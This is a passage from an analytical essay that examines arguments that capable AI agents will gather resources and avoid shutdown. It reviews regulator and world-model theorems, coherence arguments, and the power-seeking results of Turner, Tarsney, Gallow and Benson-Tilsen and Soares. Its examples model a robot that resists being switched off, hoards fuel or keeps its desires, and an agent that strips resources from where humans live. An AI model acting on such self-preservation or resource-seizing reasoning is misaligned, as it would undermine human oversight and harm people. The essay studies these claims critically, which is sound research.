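A regulator can also change its surroundings so that fewer disturbances reach it. Ashby counts a rabbit's burrow and a hermit crab's shell as part of the machinery that protects the animal, and remarks that an environment can't be abolished but "can usually be manipulated". This part of the law gives the inference some support, unlike the rest. A machine that controls the climate in a greenhouse might keep the temperature steadier by locking the door than by responding each time someone leaves it open. Locking the door would be a form of control over the people outside, although the machine would need fewer responses and perhaps less fuel.

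But a steerer can have a shelter without building one or shutting anyone out. Someone else may insulate the house, or an engineer may put a delicate instrument in a quiet basement. A shelter that already keeps out enough disturbance doesn't need to grow. In Ashby's scheme, good regulation can also increase someone else's control. If a controller chooses the target and the regulator reliably produces it whatever the disturbances, the controller has complete control over the outcome. This requires the regulator to treat the controller's choices as instructions rather than disturbances to block.

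### Must a good regulator be a model?

Regulators that act before an error appears can do better than a thermostat, but they need information about what is coming. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that a successful regulator has to model the system it regulates. They define success as making the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest such regulator has exactly one response for each state of the system.

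The proof starts from the opposite assumption, that a regulator with the lowest possible outcome entropy sometimes makes different responses to the same state of the system, leading to different outcomes. The regulator could then choose whichever of those outcomes is more common overall a little more often. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, contradicting the assumption that it was already as low as possible. So all the responses the regulator makes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and the simplest regulator uses just one response for each state. In the house, this gives a list that pairs each kind of weather with a furnace setting. Conant and Ashby call such a pairing a model.

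This is a weak sense of "model". If insulation keeps a house at the same temperature in all weathers, a furnace that is permanently off counts as a model, because it has one response for each kind of weather, albeit always the same one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models*, citing the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Minimal entropy is also a poor definition of success, since a house that is always freezing achieves it. The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other optimal regulators need not be models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex".

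In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator receives partial information about a system and must decide what to store before it learns which task it faces. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the smallest store that still allows the best choice must keep everything the early information implied about the system, which in effect means a probability for each state the system might be in. This rules out a constant response, but the argument still assumes that the regulator chooses optimally.

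### What robust and general agents have to know

Two later theorems allow for imperfect choices. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) measure performance by *regret*, which is how far an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. They prove that, for almost all tasks of a certain kind, any agent with low regret across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. When regret is small, the possible error in the model grows in proportion to the regret.

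The method works backward from the agent's choices. For example, someone decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. A researcher makes rain more likely, or interferes with the barometer, and records the points at which the decision changes. From these points, the researcher can infer how the causes of rain are connected and how strongly.

The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but gathering fuel changes how much is left and where it is. So the theorem describes what a robust agent has to know when it can't acquire anything.

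Richens and colleagues remove this restriction in the 2025 paper. They consider agents that can pursue goals made up of as many as n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1, for example, it must be at least 90% of the best possible chance. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or maximizes expected utility.

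Again, the agent's choices reveal what it has learned. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. A researcher can offer the agent a choice between two goals, one that it achieves if the gate opens at most k times in 100 pulls and one that it achieves if the gate opens more often. As k rises past about 70, a competent agent will switch from one goal to the other. Anyone who asks enough questions like this can work out the probability without looking inside the agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, the error in the estimate is at most

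√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals and about 0.03 for one that can handle 501. Even with δ = 0.9, meaning the agent may be only a tenth as successful as an optimal one, the limit at 501 sub-goals is 0.1. In experiments with randomly generated environments of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

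*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can observe only partly. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) belongs to the same line of work on "selection theorems", which derive facts about an agent's makeup from its success.

These results support part of the inference. A steerer that can pursue many long and varied goals must have learned a lot about how its surroundings respond to its actions, perhaps including how to get fuel, though a steerer with one simple target need not have. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that depend only on the next step even though its behavior reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities.

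However, the knowledge may be present only in a weak sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Even an agent that plans with its model need not acquire anything. An accurate model of a house and its oil supply is equally useful for filling the tank and for getting through the winter on as little oil as possible.

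The 2025 theorem also leaves out some of the events that matter most for self-protection. It assumes that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, which rules out permanent shutdown and any other irreversible loss. Its guarantee is also weak for rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of leading to some state, an agent with δ = 0.1 and 51 sub-goals could be off by about two percentage points, twice the true figure. The agent could therefore perform well on all those goals without having learned that the event can happen.

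## If resources help in most conditions, must a reliable steerer gather them?

Several philosophers have objected to Bostrom's step from the claim that resources are useful to the claim that agents will pursue them. They argue that something can be useful to almost everyone without almost everyone pursuing it. For example, an agent can know where to find fuel and how much it would help, and still not collect it.

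### Having fuel and fetching it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. Whether it makes sense to pursue something useful also depends on how much time and other resources the attempt takes, how likely it is to work, what happens if it fails and what else the agent could be doing.

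Gallow thinks that talking about what an AI will be "incentivised" to do hides this difference. The usefulness claim is much easier to defend, and some definitions make it trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then more power is always useful. Gallow replies that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but that this is no reason to expect robots to carry them around.

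Gathering resources can also get in the way of a goal. Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or improve its own mind, the milk would arrive later.

A common reply is that a very intelligent machine could acquire resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is already assuming something about the machine's desires. I find this only partly convincing for steerers, since some downsides are delays and accidents that lower the chance of reaching the target. A fast and careful machine has fewer of these, whatever its target is. But it may also need fewer resources, because it wastes less.

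Thorstad adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

### Ten routes to a weather station

An invented example shows what more is needed before a steerer gathers a useful resource. A delivery robot has to reach a weather station by one of ten equally likely routes, and it can load a spare can of fuel before it leaves. On seven long routes, the can greatly improves its chances. On two, the only danger is a locked gate, so the can makes no difference. The last route crosses a weak bridge, which may not hold the extra weight.

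| Routes | Chance of arriving without the can | Chance with the can |
|---|---|---|
| Seven long routes | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two with a locked gate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One with a weak bridge | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average over all ten | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The average with the can is (7 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.74. So spare fuel helps in most conditions, as line 2 of the inference requires, and also on average.

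If the robot has to choose one policy before it knows its route, and picks the one with the higher average, it will always load the can. An engineer could also make the choice by comparing test results for two versions and keeping the one that loads the can, or trial and error could select that version. The robot would then stockpile fuel without knowing what it is for.

The robot does better if it can look at the map first. It takes the can on the seven long routes and leaves it behind when it has to cross the bridge. The can makes no difference on the two gated routes. Its average chance of arriving is now (7 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.78, and it gathers fuel only where fuel helps. But if stopping to read the map lowers the chance of arriving by more than four percentage points, the robot should skip the map and always load the can.

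The choice also depends on using the average. Suppose the station's staff instead want the robot's chance of success on its worst route to be as high as possible. Without the can, the robot has at least an even chance on every route. With it, the chance on the worst route is only one in ten, so they would leave the can behind. But if they count the routes on which the robot is at least 80% reliable, they would take the can, because there are seven such routes with it and none without it. "More robust" could mean either of these, so which policy is more robust depends on the meaning chosen.

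A resource can help in most conditions and still lower the average chance of success. If the can raised the chance to 0.6 on seven routes but lowered it to 0.1 on the other three, the average would fall to 0.45.

So far the can has been sitting by the door. Suppose the robot has to go and find one, and that if it fails, it sets out late with only a 0.2 chance of arriving. If the search succeeds with probability q, the average chance of arriving is

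0.74q + 0.2(1 − q)

This exceeds 0.5 only when q is above about 0.56. If the search fails half the time, the robot should not search for fuel, even though having it would be just as useful as before. The calculation illustrates Gallow's point about the billionaire.

If a robot has no way to load a can and no designer gives it one, it will keep arriving half the time. A better policy exists, but nothing in the robot or its history leads it to follow that policy.

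### More fuel rather than what?

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that we can't even tell whether resources are useful until we know what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. On the most common account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than some baseline, but the right baseline is hard to find.

One candidate is the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Sharadin imagines Artie, a job applicant who will get the job only if he leaves the hiring department alone. Doing nothing is then his best option, but on this account it doesn't promote his goal, because it can't give him a better chance than doing nothing would. Another candidate is the chance of success if the agent doesn't perform the act. Suppose Artie will get the job if he writes to either the department chair or the dean, and will write to the dean if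 he doesn't write to the chair. On this account, writing to the chair doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees him the job.

The chance of success just before the act doesn't work as a baseline either. Artie, now employed, wants tenure. He will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure is about 91%. Publishing occasionally would give him a 75% chance, and not publishing would give him almost none. Since 75% is below the 91% baseline, publishing occasionally would count as working against tenure, which seems absurd.

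Sharadin's solution is that promotion always involves a comparison between two acts. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. So any claim that gathering resources promotes most goals is incomplete without a stated alternative.

Sharadin applies this to Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence would have reason to acquire resources without limit. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than nothing would promote almost any goal, but that should worry us only if an agent has no option in between. Sharadin compares this to the reason almost anyone has to eat people rather than poison, which doesn't make us fear our neighbors. It would be much more alarming if acquiring an extreme amount rather than a moderate one promoted most goals, but Sharadin denies that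 it does. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

The gum example is slightly oversimplified. The dollar might fall down a drain, or the price might have gone up, so a person who already had a million dollars would be very slightly more likely to get the gum. Acquiring a million dollars first would be a poor way to get gum today. But when a goal has no deadline, extreme resources often make success only very slightly more likely than moderate resources do, and what an agent does then depends on whether it acts on such tiny differences.

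Sharadin's argument does little to undermine the case for gathering a modest amount of resources. Loading one can of fuel rather than none promotes the robot's goal, since the average rises from 0.50 to 0.74. We can't tell from this comparison whether a second can would help or only put more weight on the bridge.

### Must capable agents maximize?

We can infer much more safely that an expected utility maximizer will pursue resources that are useful to it. If arriving at the weather station is worth 1, not arriving is worth 0 and nothing else matters, a maximizer takes whichever available policy gives the best chance of arriving, after accounting for any way that getting fuel could lower that chance. So the inference would be much stronger if every reliable steerer had to be a maximizer.

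In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partially defends the idea that power helps with most goals, and simply assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption about how an agent chooses, though it leaves open what the agent wants. Writers who try to justify it usually use coherence arguments, but Tarsney is skeptical of them.

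Coherence arguments begin with examples of waste, such as Omohundro's driver who goes in circles. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy would be better in some way the agent cares about and no worse in any other. The argument is that agents who don't act like expected utility maximizers are liable to follow dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced agents won't do this, so they will act like maximizers.

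The mathematical result most often behind this argument is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. Someone can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
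- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when someone mixes each of them with the same chance of Z.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that dominated strategies appear in neither the theorem nor its conditions. The connection has to come from *money pumps*, series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Money-pump arguments need further assumptions about how the agent behaves, and Thornley thinks an important one is doubtful.

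Thornley's main example concerns completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may well not change that. If they were indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this lack of preference a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out. An agent with such a gap might trade an egg and a dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would then keep the album. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this rule never makes it act against a preference. The agent then wastes nothing, yet it still doesn't maximize expected utility. Thornley adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's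 money pumps for the other three conditions all assume completeness.

Adam Bales, a philosopher whose doubts Thorstad cites, agrees with Bostrom that an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies. Company boards keep voting by majority even though this can give them inconsistent preferences. If one director ranks X above Y above Z, another ranks Y above Z above X, and a third ranks Z above X above Y, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that an agent could put into something else. Bales still expects some pressure toward behaving like a maximizer, mostly in situations where exploitation is a real risk.

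### Anything can count as maximizing

Even a successful coherence argument might not tell us much about behavior. In 2018, Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that an observer can describe any policy whatsoever as maximizing utility. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

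The agent gets a point at every step for doing what it does anyway. No other policy can score as high, so the agent maximizes U perfectly.

A thermostat and furnace also qualify as a perfect maximizer if the furnace earns a point each hour for switching on and off just as it does. Over a thousand hours, it earns a thousand points. If it stopped to order oil, it would lose a point, because ordering oil is not something it does, so gathering resources would not raise its score. Shah denies that intelligence alone makes a system pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and treats whether people are likely to build systems that do as a separate question.

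In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts the construction but focuses on when it is *useful* to describe something as a maximizer. The function U doesn't help predict the furnace, because you have to know what the furnace will do before you can write U down. Fernandez argues that if it is useful to model a system as a maximizer, its behavior will look goal-directed, at least to the person modeling it. A chess program is a good candidate, because you can predict that it will win without knowing which moves it will make.

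Grace (2021) gives a stronger reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace argues that coherence can make some kinds of behavior more likely even though, as Shah shows, it doesn't rule any out. An agent's actions can look consistent to an observer while its preferences conflict. If the agent or its makers notice the conflict, they have a reason to fix it, and the agent's behavior may then change.

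Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the one it had for $5. An observer can always suppose that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it really wants a good membership and more money for its user, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We would expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off.

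Grace guesses that such repairs usually leave an agent much as it was, but less wasteful. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses is more likely to settle on a fixed exchange rate of twelve to one than to develop an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride dolphins. Because it no longer undoes its own work, it will tend to pursue its goals more effectively.

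I think Grace is right that Shah's construction doesn't remove this pressure. Grace also acknowledges that it's unclear how strong the pressure is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences, such as a thermostat, which has no conflict to resolve. The pressure also acts on whatever the agent already wants, so a more consistent gym assistant would waste less money but would not necessarily try to earn any.

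### Why would outcomes matter to the agent?

Yudkowsky has recently objected that Shah's construction misses the practical point. Strange preferences for entire histories are possible, he argues, but training that grades an AI on later outcomes would weed them out, because strategies that run in circles would score badly. Natural selection does much the same to animals.

According to one response on the forum where Shah's essay appeared, the argument then needs two parts. First, something has to make the agent care about outcomes. Only then can we argue that a very competent agent will seek resources because they help bring those outcomes about. An agent that just likes acting at random can satisfy its preferences perfectly without gathering any resources. Training on outcomes is one plausible way to make an agent care about them, and AI companies increasingly train their systems by rewarding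 them for completing long tasks. But that is a fact about how people build these systems, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about consistent preferences.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, distinguishes preferences about how the world ends up after an action from preferences about anything else, including what happens along the way. A courier may want the parcel to arrive and also want not to drive through the park, however much time that would save. Byrnes expects very capable AI to have some preferences about outcomes, because ambitious projects need them, but he doubts that all its preferences must be about outcomes. He thinks Yudkowsky assumes they must be, without proving it, when he argues for utility maximization, though Byrnes allows that he may be misreading Yudkowsky.

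One of three reasons Byrnes considers for expecting an AI to care only about outcomes is that AIs with other scruples would lose to competitors. He replies that an AI could have such scruples and still be capable enough to prevent any rival from appearing, and suggests that a million fast copies of John von Neumann could do this. Another reason is that an AI's preferences about outcomes would gradually override its other preferences as it reflected on them. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated, because an AI might apply its full intelligence to being a good friend, for example, rather than treat friendship as a rule to get around.

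Byrnes takes the argument from training more seriously. If training selects whatever earns the most reward, it may favor systems that care only about earning it. He calls this a real and frightening possibility for the brain-like AI he has in mind under the usual kinds of reward, but he thinks other kinds might avoid it.

### What a target leaves undecided

Robust steering requires a target among outcomes, which coherence alone does not provide. The behavior of a robot twitching on the floor is consistent with some utility function over whole histories, but if you move the robot, it doesn't return to any particular result. If you block the delivery robot's road, it finds another way to the weather station. That is enough to say that an outcome matters to it in the behavioral sense, and to predict where it will end up.

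However, a target set only separates success from failure. It doesn't determine whether the robot would rather arrive late or drive across somebody's flower bed, or whether it has a preference at all. The robot's reliability also doesn't imply that it will try to become as reliable as possible.

Suppose the robot already arrives 99% of the time, and a detour to fetch fuel would raise this to 99.9%. Let arriving be worth 1, failing to arrive 0, and let w be the value it loses by making the detour, perhaps because it disturbs people on the way. A maximizer of this kind makes the detour if

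0.999 − w > 0.99

which means that w must be less than 0.009. If w is 0, the robot fetches the fuel. If w is 0.01, it drives straight to the station. Both robots arrive at least 99 times in 100, and an observer who had only tested whether they arrive might not notice that one of them was collecting fuel.

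## What do the theorems show about agents that choose optimally?

Whether a robot that always takes its best option will stop to fetch more fuel depends on what it values, which an observer may not know. Several researchers have worked out what to expect of such an agent by considering a range of things it might value and asking which choices would be best for most of them. Their results bear on the pursuit claim as well as the usefulness claim, because an optimal agent does whatever is best for it after taking the drawbacks into account.

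### Four relabelings out of six

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which models the world as a *Markov decision process* with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Every state has a reward, which the agent collects on each visit. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ, the *discount rate*, is a number from 0 to 1. A *policy* specifies an action for each state, and is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total.

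Suppose a delivery robot can either let its owner switch it off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it enters a hallway and then moves permanently to either the garage or the weather station. The three final states have rewards of 5, 3 and 1 in some order, and the robot is so patient that only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards:

| Off | Garage | Station | Best choice |
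|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Off |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Off |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Stay on |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Stay on |

Staying on is optimal in four of the six relabelings. More generally, if staying on leads to k final states and shutting down leads to one, the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the k + 1 states, so staying on is optimal in k/(k + 1) of the relabelings. That fraction is 2/3 when k is 2 and 99% when k is 99.

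Turner and colleagues prove a more general result by pairing relabelings. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action (the larger branch) include a copy of those open after another (the smaller branch), with different states in the same roles. Whenever the rewards make the smaller branch strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger branch strictly better. This pairs each relabeling that favors the smaller branch with one that favors the larger, so at least as many relabelings favor the larger branch as favor the smaller. The result holds at any discount rate, as long as the agent has no other way into either branch.

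"Most" in the general theorem means only that the larger branch does at least as well as the smaller one for at least half of the relabelings, whatever rewards one starts with. The 99% figure comes from the extra symmetry of the robot's choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes theorems that quantify the tendency. Thorstad objects that facts about relabelings are little help in predicting what any particular agent will do.

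The result also depends on how much the agent values future reward. At a discount rate of 0, the robot cares only about the next state, which is either off or the hallway, and the two are equally likely to be optimal however many rooms lie beyond the hallway. The shutdown theorem applies to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues apply it to Pac-Man, at a moment when going left means immediate death and other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. For most rewards, including ones unrelated to the usual score, it is optimal not to go left.

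With 100 final states, the robot settles in any particular one, such as the weather station or being off, for only 1% of relabelings. If a robot can move around freely, Turner and colleagues would expect it not to idle forever in the middle of one room, though it might well pass through. But it can't leave the off state, so to end up anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

These figures change for a steerer with a broad target set. Suppose every final state in the target set has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. If the target set contains only one of the 100 final states, staying on is strictly better for 99% of the possible target sets. If it contains 50, half of the possible target sets include being off, so the robot succeeds with those whether it stays on or not. The robot needs to stay on for only the other half of the sets, although it never needs to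 be off.

### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can earn starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already in that state and can't affect it. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step, so an agent that gets 0.7 at every future step scores 0.7 whatever the value of γ.

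If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average value of one random state. The hallway has a power of 2/3, the average value of the better of two. This measure assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. Turner and colleagues point out that it would be odd to say a person buying a lottery ticket has the power to win just because some policy picks the winning ticket. They suggest a variant that counts only policies the agent could find.

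Optimal agents don't always tend toward the state with more power. In one of the paper's examples, two neighboring states have powers of 3/4 and 2/3, but moving to the more powerful one is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. In one layout with these numbers, the robot can go straight to the hallway or stop first in a lobby, where it can either stay for good or continue to the hallway. From the lobby, a very patient robot can reach the best of three states, so the lobby's power is 3/4. But going there is optimal only if the lobby is the best of the three, because otherwise the stop just delays the robot.

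Gathering resources can be a detour of the same kind, but Turner and colleagues prove nothing about it directly. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power from other agents. Some power-seeking in this sense is harmless. For example, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase right away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

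### A universe with resources in it

An earlier model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), includes resources explicitly. It divides a universe into separate regions. The agent's options in a region depend on the resources it allocates there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent values only the final state of each region and picks the available strategy with the highest total value across regions.

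Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what the agent does in a region it doesn't care about. They call a strategy for that region a *cheap lunch* if it produces new resources and replaces any it used along the way. Building solar panels is an example, because it takes energy at first but returns more later. If the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. This is still true if the agent cares about the region a little, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

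Benson-Tilsen and Soares's "Bit Universe" is a simple case. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and releases one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each, and the agent cares only about the first, which starts as 0000. If it uses only the first region, it has to burn two of the bits there to flip the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all four bits in the second region instead, it can flip all four in the first and score 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful maximizer would likewise take resources from the region where humans live, unless it cared enough about what happened there.

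The conclusion depends heavily on how resources work in the model. Having them is never harmful, and the agent loses nothing by taking its time because only final states count. The model therefore doesn't describe Gallow's machine that fetches milk as soon as possible. The agent also needs something to spend the energy on. If the first region started as 0011, the agent could finish it with two units and would gain nothing by burning the other two bits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent self-preservation only crudely, because the agent in their model stands outside its environment. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* challenges both this model and Turner's.

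### Desires drawn at random

Gallow asks whether an agent with unknown desires would tend to do the things on Bostrom's list. His model assigns a random number to every complete way the world could turn out, representing how much the agent desires it. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it. The agent maximizes expected utility.

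Gallow finds no bias toward either act in a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences. If the acts are staying on and shutting down, and no further choices follow, the agent is equally likely to choose either. He finds three biases in more complicated decisions.

With three or more options, the agent favors acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act is a weighted average of random numbers, and an average of many such numbers usually falls near the middle. If all the numbers come from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of

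σ√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. An act with one certain result has the full σ. An act with ten equally likely results has about 0.32σ, so it is seldom the worst option and seldom the best, and a maximizer takes only the best. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. Improving one's own mind may leave more, since an agent can't easily predict what it will choose afterward.

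In many simple decisions, an agent that chooses optimally is also biased toward keeping its present desires. Suppose it can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that it will choose a. If it keeps them, it gets whichever it prefers of "unchanged with a" and "unchanged with b". If it changes them, it gets "changed with a". When the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.

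The remaining bias is toward acts that leave more choices for later. Gallow imagines an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Taking the first prize is best only if the agent prefers it to all the others, so if there are ten prizes and the value the agent places on each follows the same distribution, it waits nine times out of ten. The delivery robot faces the same choice, with being off in place of the first prize. Agents have this bias whether they commit to a whole plan at the start or reconsider at each step while anticipating what they will want later.

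### More choices, but not more safety or fuel

The delivery robot has to stay on to keep its choices, but a bias toward having more choices can also lead an agent to risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose the game allows at most nine rounds. There are then ten plans, one for each number of rounds from zero to nine, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to follow any of the ten will probably play, and if it plays all nine rounds, its chance of surviving is only 19%.

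Gaining resources also doesn't always give an agent more choices. Suppose the robot can reach any of ten weather stations on one can of fuel. A second can gives it more fuel but no new destinations. If three of the stations are on an island and the last ferry leaves while the robot is fetching that can, it ends up with more fuel but only seven stations to choose from. It might also gain choices by using fuel, for example by driving to a crossroads. Gallow even doubts that getting rid of humans would leave a machine with more choices, since having other agents around tends to force more decisions on it.

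Gallow therefore finds no general bias toward survival or resources. The biases he does find make some acts more likely than others, but they don't make any of them likely. If you ask people to name a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He also proves that in a one-off choice among three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best.

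### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney defends a stronger link between power and what agents choose. In the model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery over these outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. The agent maximizes expected utility, but its utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't favor any outcome. Any range of utilities is possible, but there is no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

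The first proposition covers cases in which one set of lotteries contains all of another set plus at least one other lottery. The agent is then more likely to choose the larger set, though not certain to. For example, suppose it must choose between getting A for certain and having a free choice of A or B. It takes the free choice if it prefers B, and picks at random if it prefers A, because the two options are then equally good. If each preference is equally likely, it takes the free choice three times out of four.

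In the second proposition, the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, and the agent is certain to choose it. For example, suppose an agent faces three outcomes, A, B and C, each with a one-in-three chance. Extra fuel would let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other two at 1/4 each. The fuel makes the agent better off unless it values all three outcomes equally. If A, B and C are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, having the fuel raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.625, so it will accept up to a 20% chance that the attempt to get the fuel fails and leaves it with C.

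For the third proposition, the larger set doesn't have to contain the smaller one, only a copy of it with some outcomes swapped, much as in Turner's theorems. The agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, but it may be no more likely. Tarsney's counterexample has one path with a single lottery and another with a choice of two:

| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
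| First path | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second path, option 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second path, option 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

An agent that prefers A to B takes the first path, and one that prefers B to A takes the second. The two paths are equally likely, even though the second has more choices, because both of its options only shift probability from A to B. If the copy of the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger set, without touching its edges, the agent is again more likely to choose the larger set.

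Survival fits the first two propositions if an agent that stays on can do nothing and get the same results as if it were off. It then has every lottery that shutdown would give it, and usually others. Tarsney calls this assumption an idealization. A robot that stays on and does nothing still uses electricity, for instance, and its owner may spend the day trying to repair it. Gallow lets an agent care about which act it performs as well as what follows. On his approach, doing nothing while on and being off never lead to exactly the same world, so staying on can be worse than being off. This difference explains much of their apparent disagreement about survival.

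All-purpose resources such as money and energy fit the second proposition if they make an agent better at achieving any goal. Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous, since few resources are quite that general. Free information fits more easily, because an agent can always ignore it.

### When options can't be ranked

In most real choices, each option opens up some possibilities and closes off others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney proves that we can't rank all possible situations so that a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets the agent give any one outcome a 25% chance, leaving each of the rest with a 1/12 chance.

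An agent that values nine of the outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. To predict which option an agent chooses, we would have to know whether it values most of the outcomes or only a few.

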